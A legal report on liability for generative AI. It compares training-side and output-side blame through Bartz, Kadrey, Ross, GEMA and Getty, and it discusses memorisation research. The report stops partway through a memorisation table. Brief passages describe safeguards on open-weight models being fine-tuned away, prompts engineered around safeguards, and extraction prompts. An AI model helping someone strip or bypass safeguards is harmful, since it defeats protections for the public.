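# Responsibility for what an AI model learned and for what it outputs

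## From training data to output: where the law can attach blame

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Its developer trains it on a very large body of examples rather than writing the answers in advance, so it can answer requests nobody anticipated. Some of the answers do harm. A chatbot may reproduce a chapter of a copyrighted novel, accuse a named person of a crime that never took place, or explain to an attacker how to get into a hospital's computers.

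The law can attach blame to how the developer made the model or to what the model produced. Training-side liability is legal responsibility for acts done in making a model, such as acquiring, copying, choosing or failing to screen its training data, whatever the model later outputs. Output-side liability is legal responsibility for what a deployed model produces, whatever data went into it. A legal system can adopt either or both, and its choice affects who can sue, what they have to prove and where developers have reason to spend money. In the United States, no federal statute settles which applies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes American courts adapting doctrines from earlier technologies, each in a different way.

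### The chain of acts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, developers and data workers begin by collecting raw material from across the internet, cleaning it, removing duplicates and formatting it for training. Many also filter the data before training to remove material such as copyrighted works, personal information or dangerous knowledge.

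Acquiring a work and copying it are separate acts. Owning a book does not by itself give anyone the right to reproduce it, and developers often make several copies of a work while assembling a dataset. In a report, the US Copyright Office concluded that creating and deploying a generative system from protected material involves "multiple acts" that may infringe copyright, unless the developer has a licence or another defence (quoted in HHR Art Law, 2025).

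The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning. A model is a mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the example of 2x + 5, where the values 2 and 5 determine what the function returns for any x. A modern model has billions of such values, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model responds to an input. The weights start out random. The training procedure takes a piece of text, such as "There are few" from *Pride and Prejudice*, checks the model's prediction of the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make "people", the word Jane Austen wrote, more likely. Developers repeat this across billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

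The resulting model is good at continuing a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour in later stages, called post-training. They train the model on sample answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward solutions to mathematical or coding problems that a computer can check. Another firm can later train the model further on its own examples, which is a form of fine-tuning. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that fine-tuning can also suppress behaviour, such as giving advice on making weapons. A developer can therefore change what a model does without going back to the original data.

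The developer also decides how to release the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps control of the weights, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights.

There is usually more software between the weights and the public. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface and adds web access and content processing. Such a system may include an output filter, which blocks or alters answers without changing the weights. It usually also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words.

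A user then types a prompt, and the model calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is. Many systems choose partly at random among the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a die with an astronomical number of sides, who set the odds but did not pick the face that came up. Finally, somebody publishes the output, believes it, or runs it as code, and often the loss arises only then.

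### Who controls each act

A firm that gathers the data, trains the model and runs the chatbot controls everything except the prompt and how the output is used. Many products involve more parties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists suppliers of computing infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries that adapt or monitor models; firms that deal with the public; and users. One company may fill several of these roles.

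| Act | One firm does everything | Several firms share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring, filtering and copying data | The developer | A data supplier, the developer, or both |
| Pretraining | The developer | The developer, often on a cloud company's chips |
| Post-training | The developer | The developer, then any firm that fine-tunes the model |
| Release | The developer | The developer, then the firm that launches a product on the model |
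| Filters and system prompt | The developer | The firm that runs the product, plus any checks the developer keeps on its interface |
| Prompt | The user | The user |
| Use of the output | The user | The user, or a business customer |

The form of release also matters. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, fix flaws found after launch, and cut off a customer, even one that has fine-tuned its own version through the interface. It can do none of this with an open-weight model. Ramakrishnan points out that anyone with a little technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also remove its output filter.

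Hilbert considers a case in which one company supplies the data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth puts it on the market, and a user then does harm with it. Working out each party's contribution is hard, partly because different inputs can lead to the same output, as Hopkins and colleagues explain, so an answer can't be traced to a unique source.

Lawmakers have begun to divide responsibility along the chain in different ways. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), product liability makes everyone in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person, and the firms sort out afterwards who pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act treats a downstream firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026)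 describes a 2026 Colorado law under which developers and deployers share liability for certain discrimination claims over automated decisions in proportion to their fault.

### How an output relates to the data

Whether blame for an output can travel back up the chain to the data depends on what the model took from that data.

Sometimes a model repeats what it learned from. Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a passage or image from its training data nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats it as a fact about the weights and keeps it apart from extraction, which happens when the model actually produces the text. A striking case is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Cooper and colleagues extracted the entire book, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word from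 Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model made by Meta. Few books come out like that. In the tests behind *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which covered 14 models and 200 books, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. (Researchers look for long matches, since short ones can occur by chance.)

An ability is different, because a model can learn it from many documents without repeating any of them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of two models' answers. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half asked for simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For the factual questions, the answer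 appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did. The influential documents for those questions often demonstrated a method, and each contributed relatively little. The mathematics was easy and the sample covered only part of the training data, so the finding is only suggestive about an ability such as writing malicious code. But it shows why a claimant may be unable to name the document that taught a model to do something.

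A model can also state a falsehood that appears in no training document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none got the title or year right. The paper proves that pretraining would lead a model to produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. This is because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training often fails to fix this because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

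These differences affect what a claimant can complain about. In the Harry Potter case, a claimant can object to both the copy used in training and the copy in the output. The sum can't be traced to a particular document that a claimant could object to. There may be no offending document at all behind an invented dissertation title, but a claimant could still criticise how the developer trained and tested the model.

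### What a claimant would have to prove

Negligence and strict liability are the two standards that recur in these disputes. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the claimant has to show what a careful defendant would have done differently. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must still connect the harm to the defendant's activity or product. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Most states have not settled whether a model counts as a "product", which would bring in some stricter rules.

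A successful claimant usually wants damages or an injunction. Damages are money the court makes the defendant pay, normally to compensate for the claimant's loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as distributing a model. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between halting, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. Damages mainly compensate, so anyone who wants a model changed or withdrawn will generally need an injunction.

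Under a training-side rule, the claimant has to prove what the developer did with the data. In an American copyright suit, according to HHR Art Law, the claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. The claimant need not show that the model ever reproduced a line, and the dispute then moves to the developer's defences. Finding out what the data contained can be difficult, because developers disclose little about it. A claimant who alleges that the developer chose or screened its data carelessly must also show that better choices would have prevented the harm, which is hard to establish for an ability drawn from thousands of documents.

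Under an output-side rule, the claimant must prove what the output was, what makes it legally wrong (for example, that it is false and damaging, or copies a protected work), how it is linked to the loss, and why this defendant should answer for it when a deployer or user also played a part. The claimant does not have to examine the training data. If the standard is negligence, the claimant must also show evidence of carelessness somewhere inside a system with billions of weights. Ramakrishnan would ease that burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Hilbert would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and the company would have to rebut the presumption.

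American defendants have other defenses against claims over a model's output. Peter Henderson, writing for Stanford HAI in *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), expected claimants to struggle to prove that a developer knew of a particular misuse. A developer could also argue that a user who fine-tuned the model or engineered a prompt around its safeguards had broken the causal link. Developers could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. Three years later, Hilbert finds that both protections have begun to weaken.

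If the law recognises both kinds of liability, either act can support a claim. A developer may be liable for a harmful output even if it screened its data carefully, or for unlawful copying in training even if a filter removes every copied passage from its output. A claimant who relies on both must prove each separately. Courts then have more work to do in apportionment, which means deciding what share of the loss each party bears. Hilbert notes that when several parties cause a harm that cannot be divided, the usual answer is joint and several liability, which lets the claimant recover the whole sum from any one of them.

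Courts and legislatures have imposed liability, or declined to, at most stages between training data and output, and the disputes most worth comparing are those that isolate one stage. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concern the copying of text for training. *GEMA v. OpenAI* in Germany and *Getty v. Stability AI* in England concern whether a trained model is itself a copy, and a related group of disputes concerns whether a later fix can cure unlawful training. The suits by Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck, and a Munich ruling on Google, involve false statements about people, where the training data may contain nothing wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* concern whether a chatbot can be a defective product, a question the European Union has addressed through legislation. The older law of dual-use tools is relevant because it dealt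 with abilities that have both lawful and harmful uses. Experiments on training data are also relevant, because a rule that blames the data for a harmful output rests on the assumption that different data would have prevented it.

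## Copying books to train a model: Bartz, Kadrey and Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Three American copyright cases come close to addressing liability for training alone. In each, the claimants objected to copying done to build an AI system, and none of the rulings depended on an infringing output. Anthropic won on training but lost on how it had obtained millions of its books. Meta won, though the judge warned that other developers often would not. Ross Intelligence, a small legal research company, lost in the trial court and again on appeal.

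### The fair use test

A developer that copies protected works for training without a licence needs a defence, and in all three cases that defence was fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) sets out in full:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask above all whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of standing in for it.
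2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than fact, and unpublished work more than published.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, judged against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A judge weighs the four factors together, and the defendant has to prove the defence. The factors apply to each use separately, so a company can copy the same book twice, for two purposes, and have a defence for only one of the copies.

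### Bartz v. Anthropic: one library, three uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a digital library from pirated and purchased books. It downloaded 196,640 pirated books from a collection called Books3 in early 2021, at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Starting in 2024, it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The court's opinion quotes the company's plan to "store everything forever", whether or not it trained a model on a given book.

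The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. They did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on facts that are not in dispute, and argued that all its copying served the single purpose of training. Judge William Alsup disagreed, and in June 2025 he divided the copying into three uses and applied the fair use factors to each.

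| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The scans were the easy part. Anthropic had paid for each book, and one digital copy replaced one paper copy that no longer existed.

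Alsup found that using the books for training was transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had argued that training a model resembled teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that readers may have to pay to get a book, but nobody can charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also argued that the models had memorised their prose. Alsup assumed this was true, and even that the finished models contained compressed copies of the books, but it did not change the result because Anthropic's filters stopped infringing text from reaching users. Courts in Germany and England have had to address directly whether a trained model is itself a copy.

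Anthropic had copied whole books, which normally counts against a defendant under the third factor. But the test is whether the copying was reasonably necessary, even if Anthropic could have trained on other books or on none. Alsup accepted that a model needs billions of words. Even a training set of mostly other text would need hundreds of thousands of books. He added that the amount of a work the defendant makes available to the public matters most, and Anthropic made none of the books available.

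The authors made two arguments about the market. They first argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. They also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of licence fees for training. Alsup assumed that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market.

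So the ruling on training depended in good part on whether the model's outputs infringed. The absence of infringing text helped Anthropic on three of the four factors. Alsup wrote that if users had received such text, the authors "would have a different case", which they remained free to bring. A developer that copies the same books for the same purpose but releases a model that reproduces their text can't be sure of the same result.

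Anthropic lost on the pirated library. Alsup rejected its argument that the downloads were a first step towards training, because the company had kept books after deciding never to train on them and its engineers could copy from the library for other purposes. He concluded that keeping a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use, and that each pirated copy displaced a sale. Anthropic could have bought the authors' books, as it later did.

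This leaves open whether a developer could lawfully download a pirated book, train on it at once and then delete it. Alsup strongly doubted it, calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", but he did not need to decide the point because Anthropic had deleted nothing.

The claim about training copies was also much harder to prove than the claim about the library. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made in training, and it took back a spreadsheet it had already given the authors showing what had gone into various models. For the library, most of the Books3 file names identified the book inside, and Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of the other two collections with titles, authors and ISBNs, so a claimant who challenges the acquisition of a book needs only to find it in those records.

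### The price of the pirated books

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. Under Section 504 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can choose statutory damages without proving any loss. The court or jury sets the amount for each infringed work, normally between $750 and $30,000, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Extra copies of the same work do not multiply the award, so the five pirated copies Anthropic held of Bartz's novel *The Herd* would count once.

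In July 2025 Alsup let the claim proceed as a class action on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had taken from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. With duplicates and unregistered books removed, more than seven million copies shrank to about 482,460 works. That was still enough to threaten the company:

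| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

The top row of the table was not a sound basis for planning. Alsup had held that bad faith did not affect the fair use analysis but would matter in deciding whether the infringement was wilful. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and found that the employee who downloaded Books3 and LibGen knew that both were pirated. Alsup added that buying a copy later would not erase the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

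The parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* describes the settlement as resolving past liability for pirated works only. The amount is about $3,100 per work, roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the downloaded files. The settlement gives it no licence for future training, and owners keep any claims they may have over Claude's outputs. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

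The size of the payment depended on how many eligible works were in the library, not on whether Anthropic had trained models on them, what Claude had learned from them, or how many sales the authors had lost.

### Kadrey v. Meta: harm from outputs that copy nothing

Two days after the Bartz ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, among them the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important fair use factor, the effect on the market for the books.

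Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about the downloads. Meta had obtained the books to train on them, so Chhabria judged the downloading by that purpose instead of treating it as a separate use. The facts explain part of the difference, since Alsup relied so heavily on Anthropic's permanent library. But the two approaches could lead to opposite results for a developer that uses pirated books only for training. Chhabria left for later a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books while downloading them, which can happen because file-sharing software often uploads and downloads at the same time.

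The opinion considers three ways in which training might harm the market for a book.

The first is that the model repeats the text, so that people read it there instead of buying the book. The evidence for this was thin. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data, and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the claimants' books, which is too little to replace reading one. This finding was specific to these claimants, however. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, so that novel's copyright owner would have had very different evidence.

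The second is the loss of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument, as Alsup had, because it is circular. Developers owe a fee only if training without permission is unlawful, so the lost fee cannot be the reason it is unlawful.

Chhabria took only the third theory, market dilution, seriously. On this theory, a developer trains a model on books, and the model lets anyone produce new books quickly and at almost no cost. The new books copy nobody's sentences, but some readers buy them instead of books by human authors, which reduces those authors' sales and their incentive to write. The harm comes from the volume of new books, so a claimant does not need to point to an infringing output. Chhabria expected that the effect might be slight for a famous novelist whose readers want that writer in particular, and severe for ordinary romance or spy novels, or for a new author trying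 to get noticed. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one because no pupil can turn out countless competing books. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view of dilution in its report the month before.

Meta won anyway. The authors had barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales. Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only the thirteen claimants, because the case was not a class action, and that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

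The main objection to the theory, made by Alsup, is that copyright protects authors against copying and has never protected them against competition. A new novelist who has read a hundred thrillers may take sales from all hundred authors without owing them anything. The reply is that Section 107 refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is a developer's copying of whole books, which the novelist did not do. The text of the statute supports that reply but doesn't settle how many of the lost sales a court should attribute to the copying.

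That problem of proof may matter more than the doctrine. A claimant would have to show that machine-written books compete with the claimant's own, that readers switch to them, and that training on protected books caused the lost sales. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text might dilute the same market almost as much, in which case the unlicensed copying caused little of the harm. The evidence would also become outdated quickly, because sales figures from the first years of Llama are a poor guide to how a much better model will affect the market for romance novels.

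Under the market dilution theory, the alleged infringement is still the copying done in training, but whether that copying is unlawful depends on what the model's users later produce and sell. The developer therefore would not know when it trained the model whether it was breaking the law.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a search tool that showed users nothing copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search judicial opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but above each one Westlaw prints headnotes, in which Thomson Reuters's editors briefly state the points of law it contains.

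Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' plain-language questions with relevant passages from judicial opinions. To train it, the company needed questions paired with good and bad answers. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers, including those at a subcontractor, used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross thus benefited from the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage went with which point of law.

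None of this training material reached Ross's customers. The engine searched about ten million uncopyrighted opinions and returned passages from them word for word. Ross's second question on appeal, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, was whether fair use protected internal training material for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs". Of the three cases, this one most clearly isolates liability for training, because there was no memorised text to argue about or filter out.

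In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury. Bibas (2025) revised that ruling and gave Thomson Reuters most of what it had asked for. He started with 2,830 headnotes whose text, according to Ross's own expert, closely resembled the memo questions and differed from the judicial opinions. After comparing them himself, he found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

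*Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (Englund and Marino, 2025) reports that Bibas found the second and third fair use factors favoured Ross and the first and fourth favoured Thomson Reuters. On the fourth, he held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria later refused to count that market. Bibas asked whether the copying could cost the owner money in a market that might develop, whereas Alsup and Chhabria first asked whether the owner had any right to that money.

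The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

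The threshold for originality is low. The court held that headnotes meet it because an editor chooses which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately.

The fair use defense failed mainly because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves records that Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, that its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and that some law firms switched. Ross's best argument was that it had used the headnotes only to teach a machine. According to TechSpot's report on the appeal ruling (2026), the court treated training as an "intermediate step" towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best". Customers did not see the headnotes, but that did not help Ross because they still got what they would otherwise have paid Westlaw for.

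The appeal came before final judgment and covered only originality and fair use, so the ruling does not determine what Ross owes. Ross had closed in January 2021, early in the suit.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, objected within days. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, since owning the words would then amount to owning the idea. Headnotes are a hard case for that rule. Westlaw tells its editors to be concise and generally to follow the court's own language, and there are only so many accurate ways to state a legal rule in a sentence or two. The court answered that editors also choose what to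 state. Bibas had also picked out headnotes that differed markedly from the opinions, which shows that other wordings were possible but not that there were many.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the fair use analysis in the case should also worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The argument has some force. Chatbot developers also argue that training is an internal step and that the public sees only new text, and the Third Circuit has now held that an internal step can infringe even when every output is lawful.

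But the court also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it created no new expression and only returned existing passages, and this distinction helps those developers. Alsup had used the same distinction a year earlier to explain why Bibas's decision did not apply to Anthropic. Ross used material from one tool for finding court opinions to train another, while Anthropic trained a model to write. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the Third Circuit "went out of its way" to say the case was not about generative AI, and reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately.

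The current rulings in Bartz and Ross are compatible. A chatbot trained on headnotes and sold to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw would be a hard case, because it would write new sentences, as Claude does, and compete for Westlaw's customers, as Ross did. Neither court said which of those facts should count for more. The Third Circuit's decision also does not bind the federal courts in California, where the authors sued Anthropic and Meta and where appeals go to the Ninth Circuit.

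Mills reads the Ross decision even more broadly, as holding that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. This goes further than the court's summary of its reasons, which mentions direct competition and a highly similar purpose but not licensing. If other courts adopt Mills's reading, every licence a developer buys will make it harder for the next developer to claim fair use.

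Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and included claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American statute that forbids bypassing technological locks on copyrighted works. Those claims concern how a developer obtained the text, the same issue on which the plaintiffs in Bartz won.

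## Whether a trained model is itself a copy: GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's finished models contained compressed copies of the authors' books, and found fair use anyway. In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, the Regional Court in Munich held that the weights of two OpenAI models contained copies of nine song lyrics.

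A developer usually copies works for training in one country. If the weights are a copy of those works, anyone who later stores the model on a server or sends it to a customer copies the works again. A claimant could then sue over the new copy without finding out where the training took place or waiting for a user to receive an infringing output.

### GEMA v. OpenAI: nine songs and some simple questions

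GEMA is the German society that licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. It sued OpenAI's Irish and American companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. (LG München I is the court's German abbreviation.)

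GEMA had unusually good evidence. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of a named song, then for the chorus and the first two verses. Without searching the web, the chatbot returned large parts of five of the nine songs and recognisable extracts from the other four, some of them next to verses it had made up.

OpenAI replied that a user can provoke a model into producing a text, and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 clues. The clues included six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the demonstration helped GEMA, because OpenAI's clues had led the model to each word, while GEMA's questions had supplied little more than a title. The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex.

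Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, even if that takes a device. The court held that the weights met this test. An MP3 file is still a copy although it leaves out part of the recording, and so is a JPEG file that spreads a picture's information throughout the file. So it did not matter that training had broken the lyrics up into numbers, or that nobody could point to the part of the model that held a particular song. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail.

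The difficulty with this reasoning is that a model assigns some probability to almost any text, including texts that were not in its training data. The mere ability to produce a song can't be enough to make a model a copy of it, or OpenAI's riddle would prove that every capable model is a copy of every song. The court also relied on the facts that the lyrics were in the training data and that simple prompts brought them back in recognisable form. But it set no figure for how reliably a model must reproduce a text before its weights count as a copy.

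OpenAI also relied on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. GEMA had published such a reservation, but the court refused the exception on a different ground. It divided a model's life into assembling the training data, training, and use. The exception covers copies made while assembling the data, because they only prepare for the analysis. It does not cover a copy that stays in the weights after training, because that copy serves no further analysis.

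Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, summarises the court as having excluded the training process itself from the exception. The court's reasoning is narrower, since it accepted that a developer may put bare information about language, such as syntax and word use, into the weights. But in one much broader passage, the court wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. The judgment also records that researchers have found no complete way of preventing a model from repeating its training data. Together, these statements could remove the exception even for works that leave no trace in the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the court's own distinction between learning patterns and keeping a copy.

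### Why OpenAI answered for the outputs, and not the user

The court treated the lyrics in the chatbot's answers as a separate infringement. OpenAI argued that the user who types the prompt makes the copy, much as the user of an online recording service does. German courts ask who controls the act of copying. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the prompts had only started the process without dictating its content. It accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output, as OpenAI had done with its riddle.

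Very short extracts were enough for the Munich court, which relied on 15 words from "Männer" and a 25-word chorus from "36 Grad". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, by contrast, Judge Chhabria found that 50 words from a book were too few to replace reading it. He was considering harm to the market, while the Munich court was considering whether the extract was original and recognisable. A developer whose output filter blocks only long passages could therefore satisfy an American judge and still infringe a song's copyright in Germany.

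The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to disclose its revenue from the infringements and to pay damages in an amount still to be set. It found OpenAI at least negligent. Researchers, including an OpenAI employee, had extracted training data from one of the company's earlier models in 2021, so OpenAI had known of the problem for years. The court refused OpenAI's request for a six-month grace period because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier and OpenAI itself had said that training a new model would take six months. GEMA lost one claim, over altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the original writers. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

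### Getty v. Stability AI: a training claim with no training in Britain

Getty Images licenses photographs. It accused Stability AI of scraping millions of them to train Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. NIPC Law's *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard the case in June 2025 and that Getty dropped much of it during the trial.

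Getty's claim about training failed because British copyright law restricts copying in Britain, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training or development there, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. Getty also abandoned its copyright claim over the model's outputs and, once the training claim was gone, its claim over its database.

That left secondary infringement. A person commits it by importing, possessing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", even if someone else made it. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs. Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an article. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model that has never stored the photographs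 is not one, even if making it involved copying them.

The two courts therefore disagreed less than their results suggest. Getty argued that the weights were unlawful because of how Stability AI had produced them, not that they stored its photographs. Smith rejected that argument, and the Munich court did not suggest that training without a surviving copy would be enough to make weights infringing. GEMA argued that its lyrics were still in the weights, and got the model to output them. If a claimant brought similar evidence to an English court, it would raise a question that Smith did not have to answer, and her reasoning would leave room for the claimant to win.

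Getty partly succeeded in its trade mark claim over outputs. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a distorted Getty Images or iStock watermark, presumably because so many training images carried the mark. Smith held that some of these pictures infringed Getty's trade marks, since a viewer might connect them with the company. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic. For this claim, Getty did not have to show where the training had happened, only what British users could receive. But the claim protects the watermark, not the photographs, so a developer could stop the infringement by removing the mark from its outputs and go on using the same model.

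The appeal is pending, according to Hogan Lovells. Getty has also sued Stability AI in the United States.

### How to measure what a model has memorised

If liability depends on whether a work survives in the weights, courts need a way to find out. The usual measure starts from the probability that a model gives to each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability that it produces a whole passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has got all the earlier ones right:

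P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Small differences in each token's probability compound quickly. The table shows this for a passage of 50 tokens, roughly two or three sentences, assuming for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries for one exact copy |
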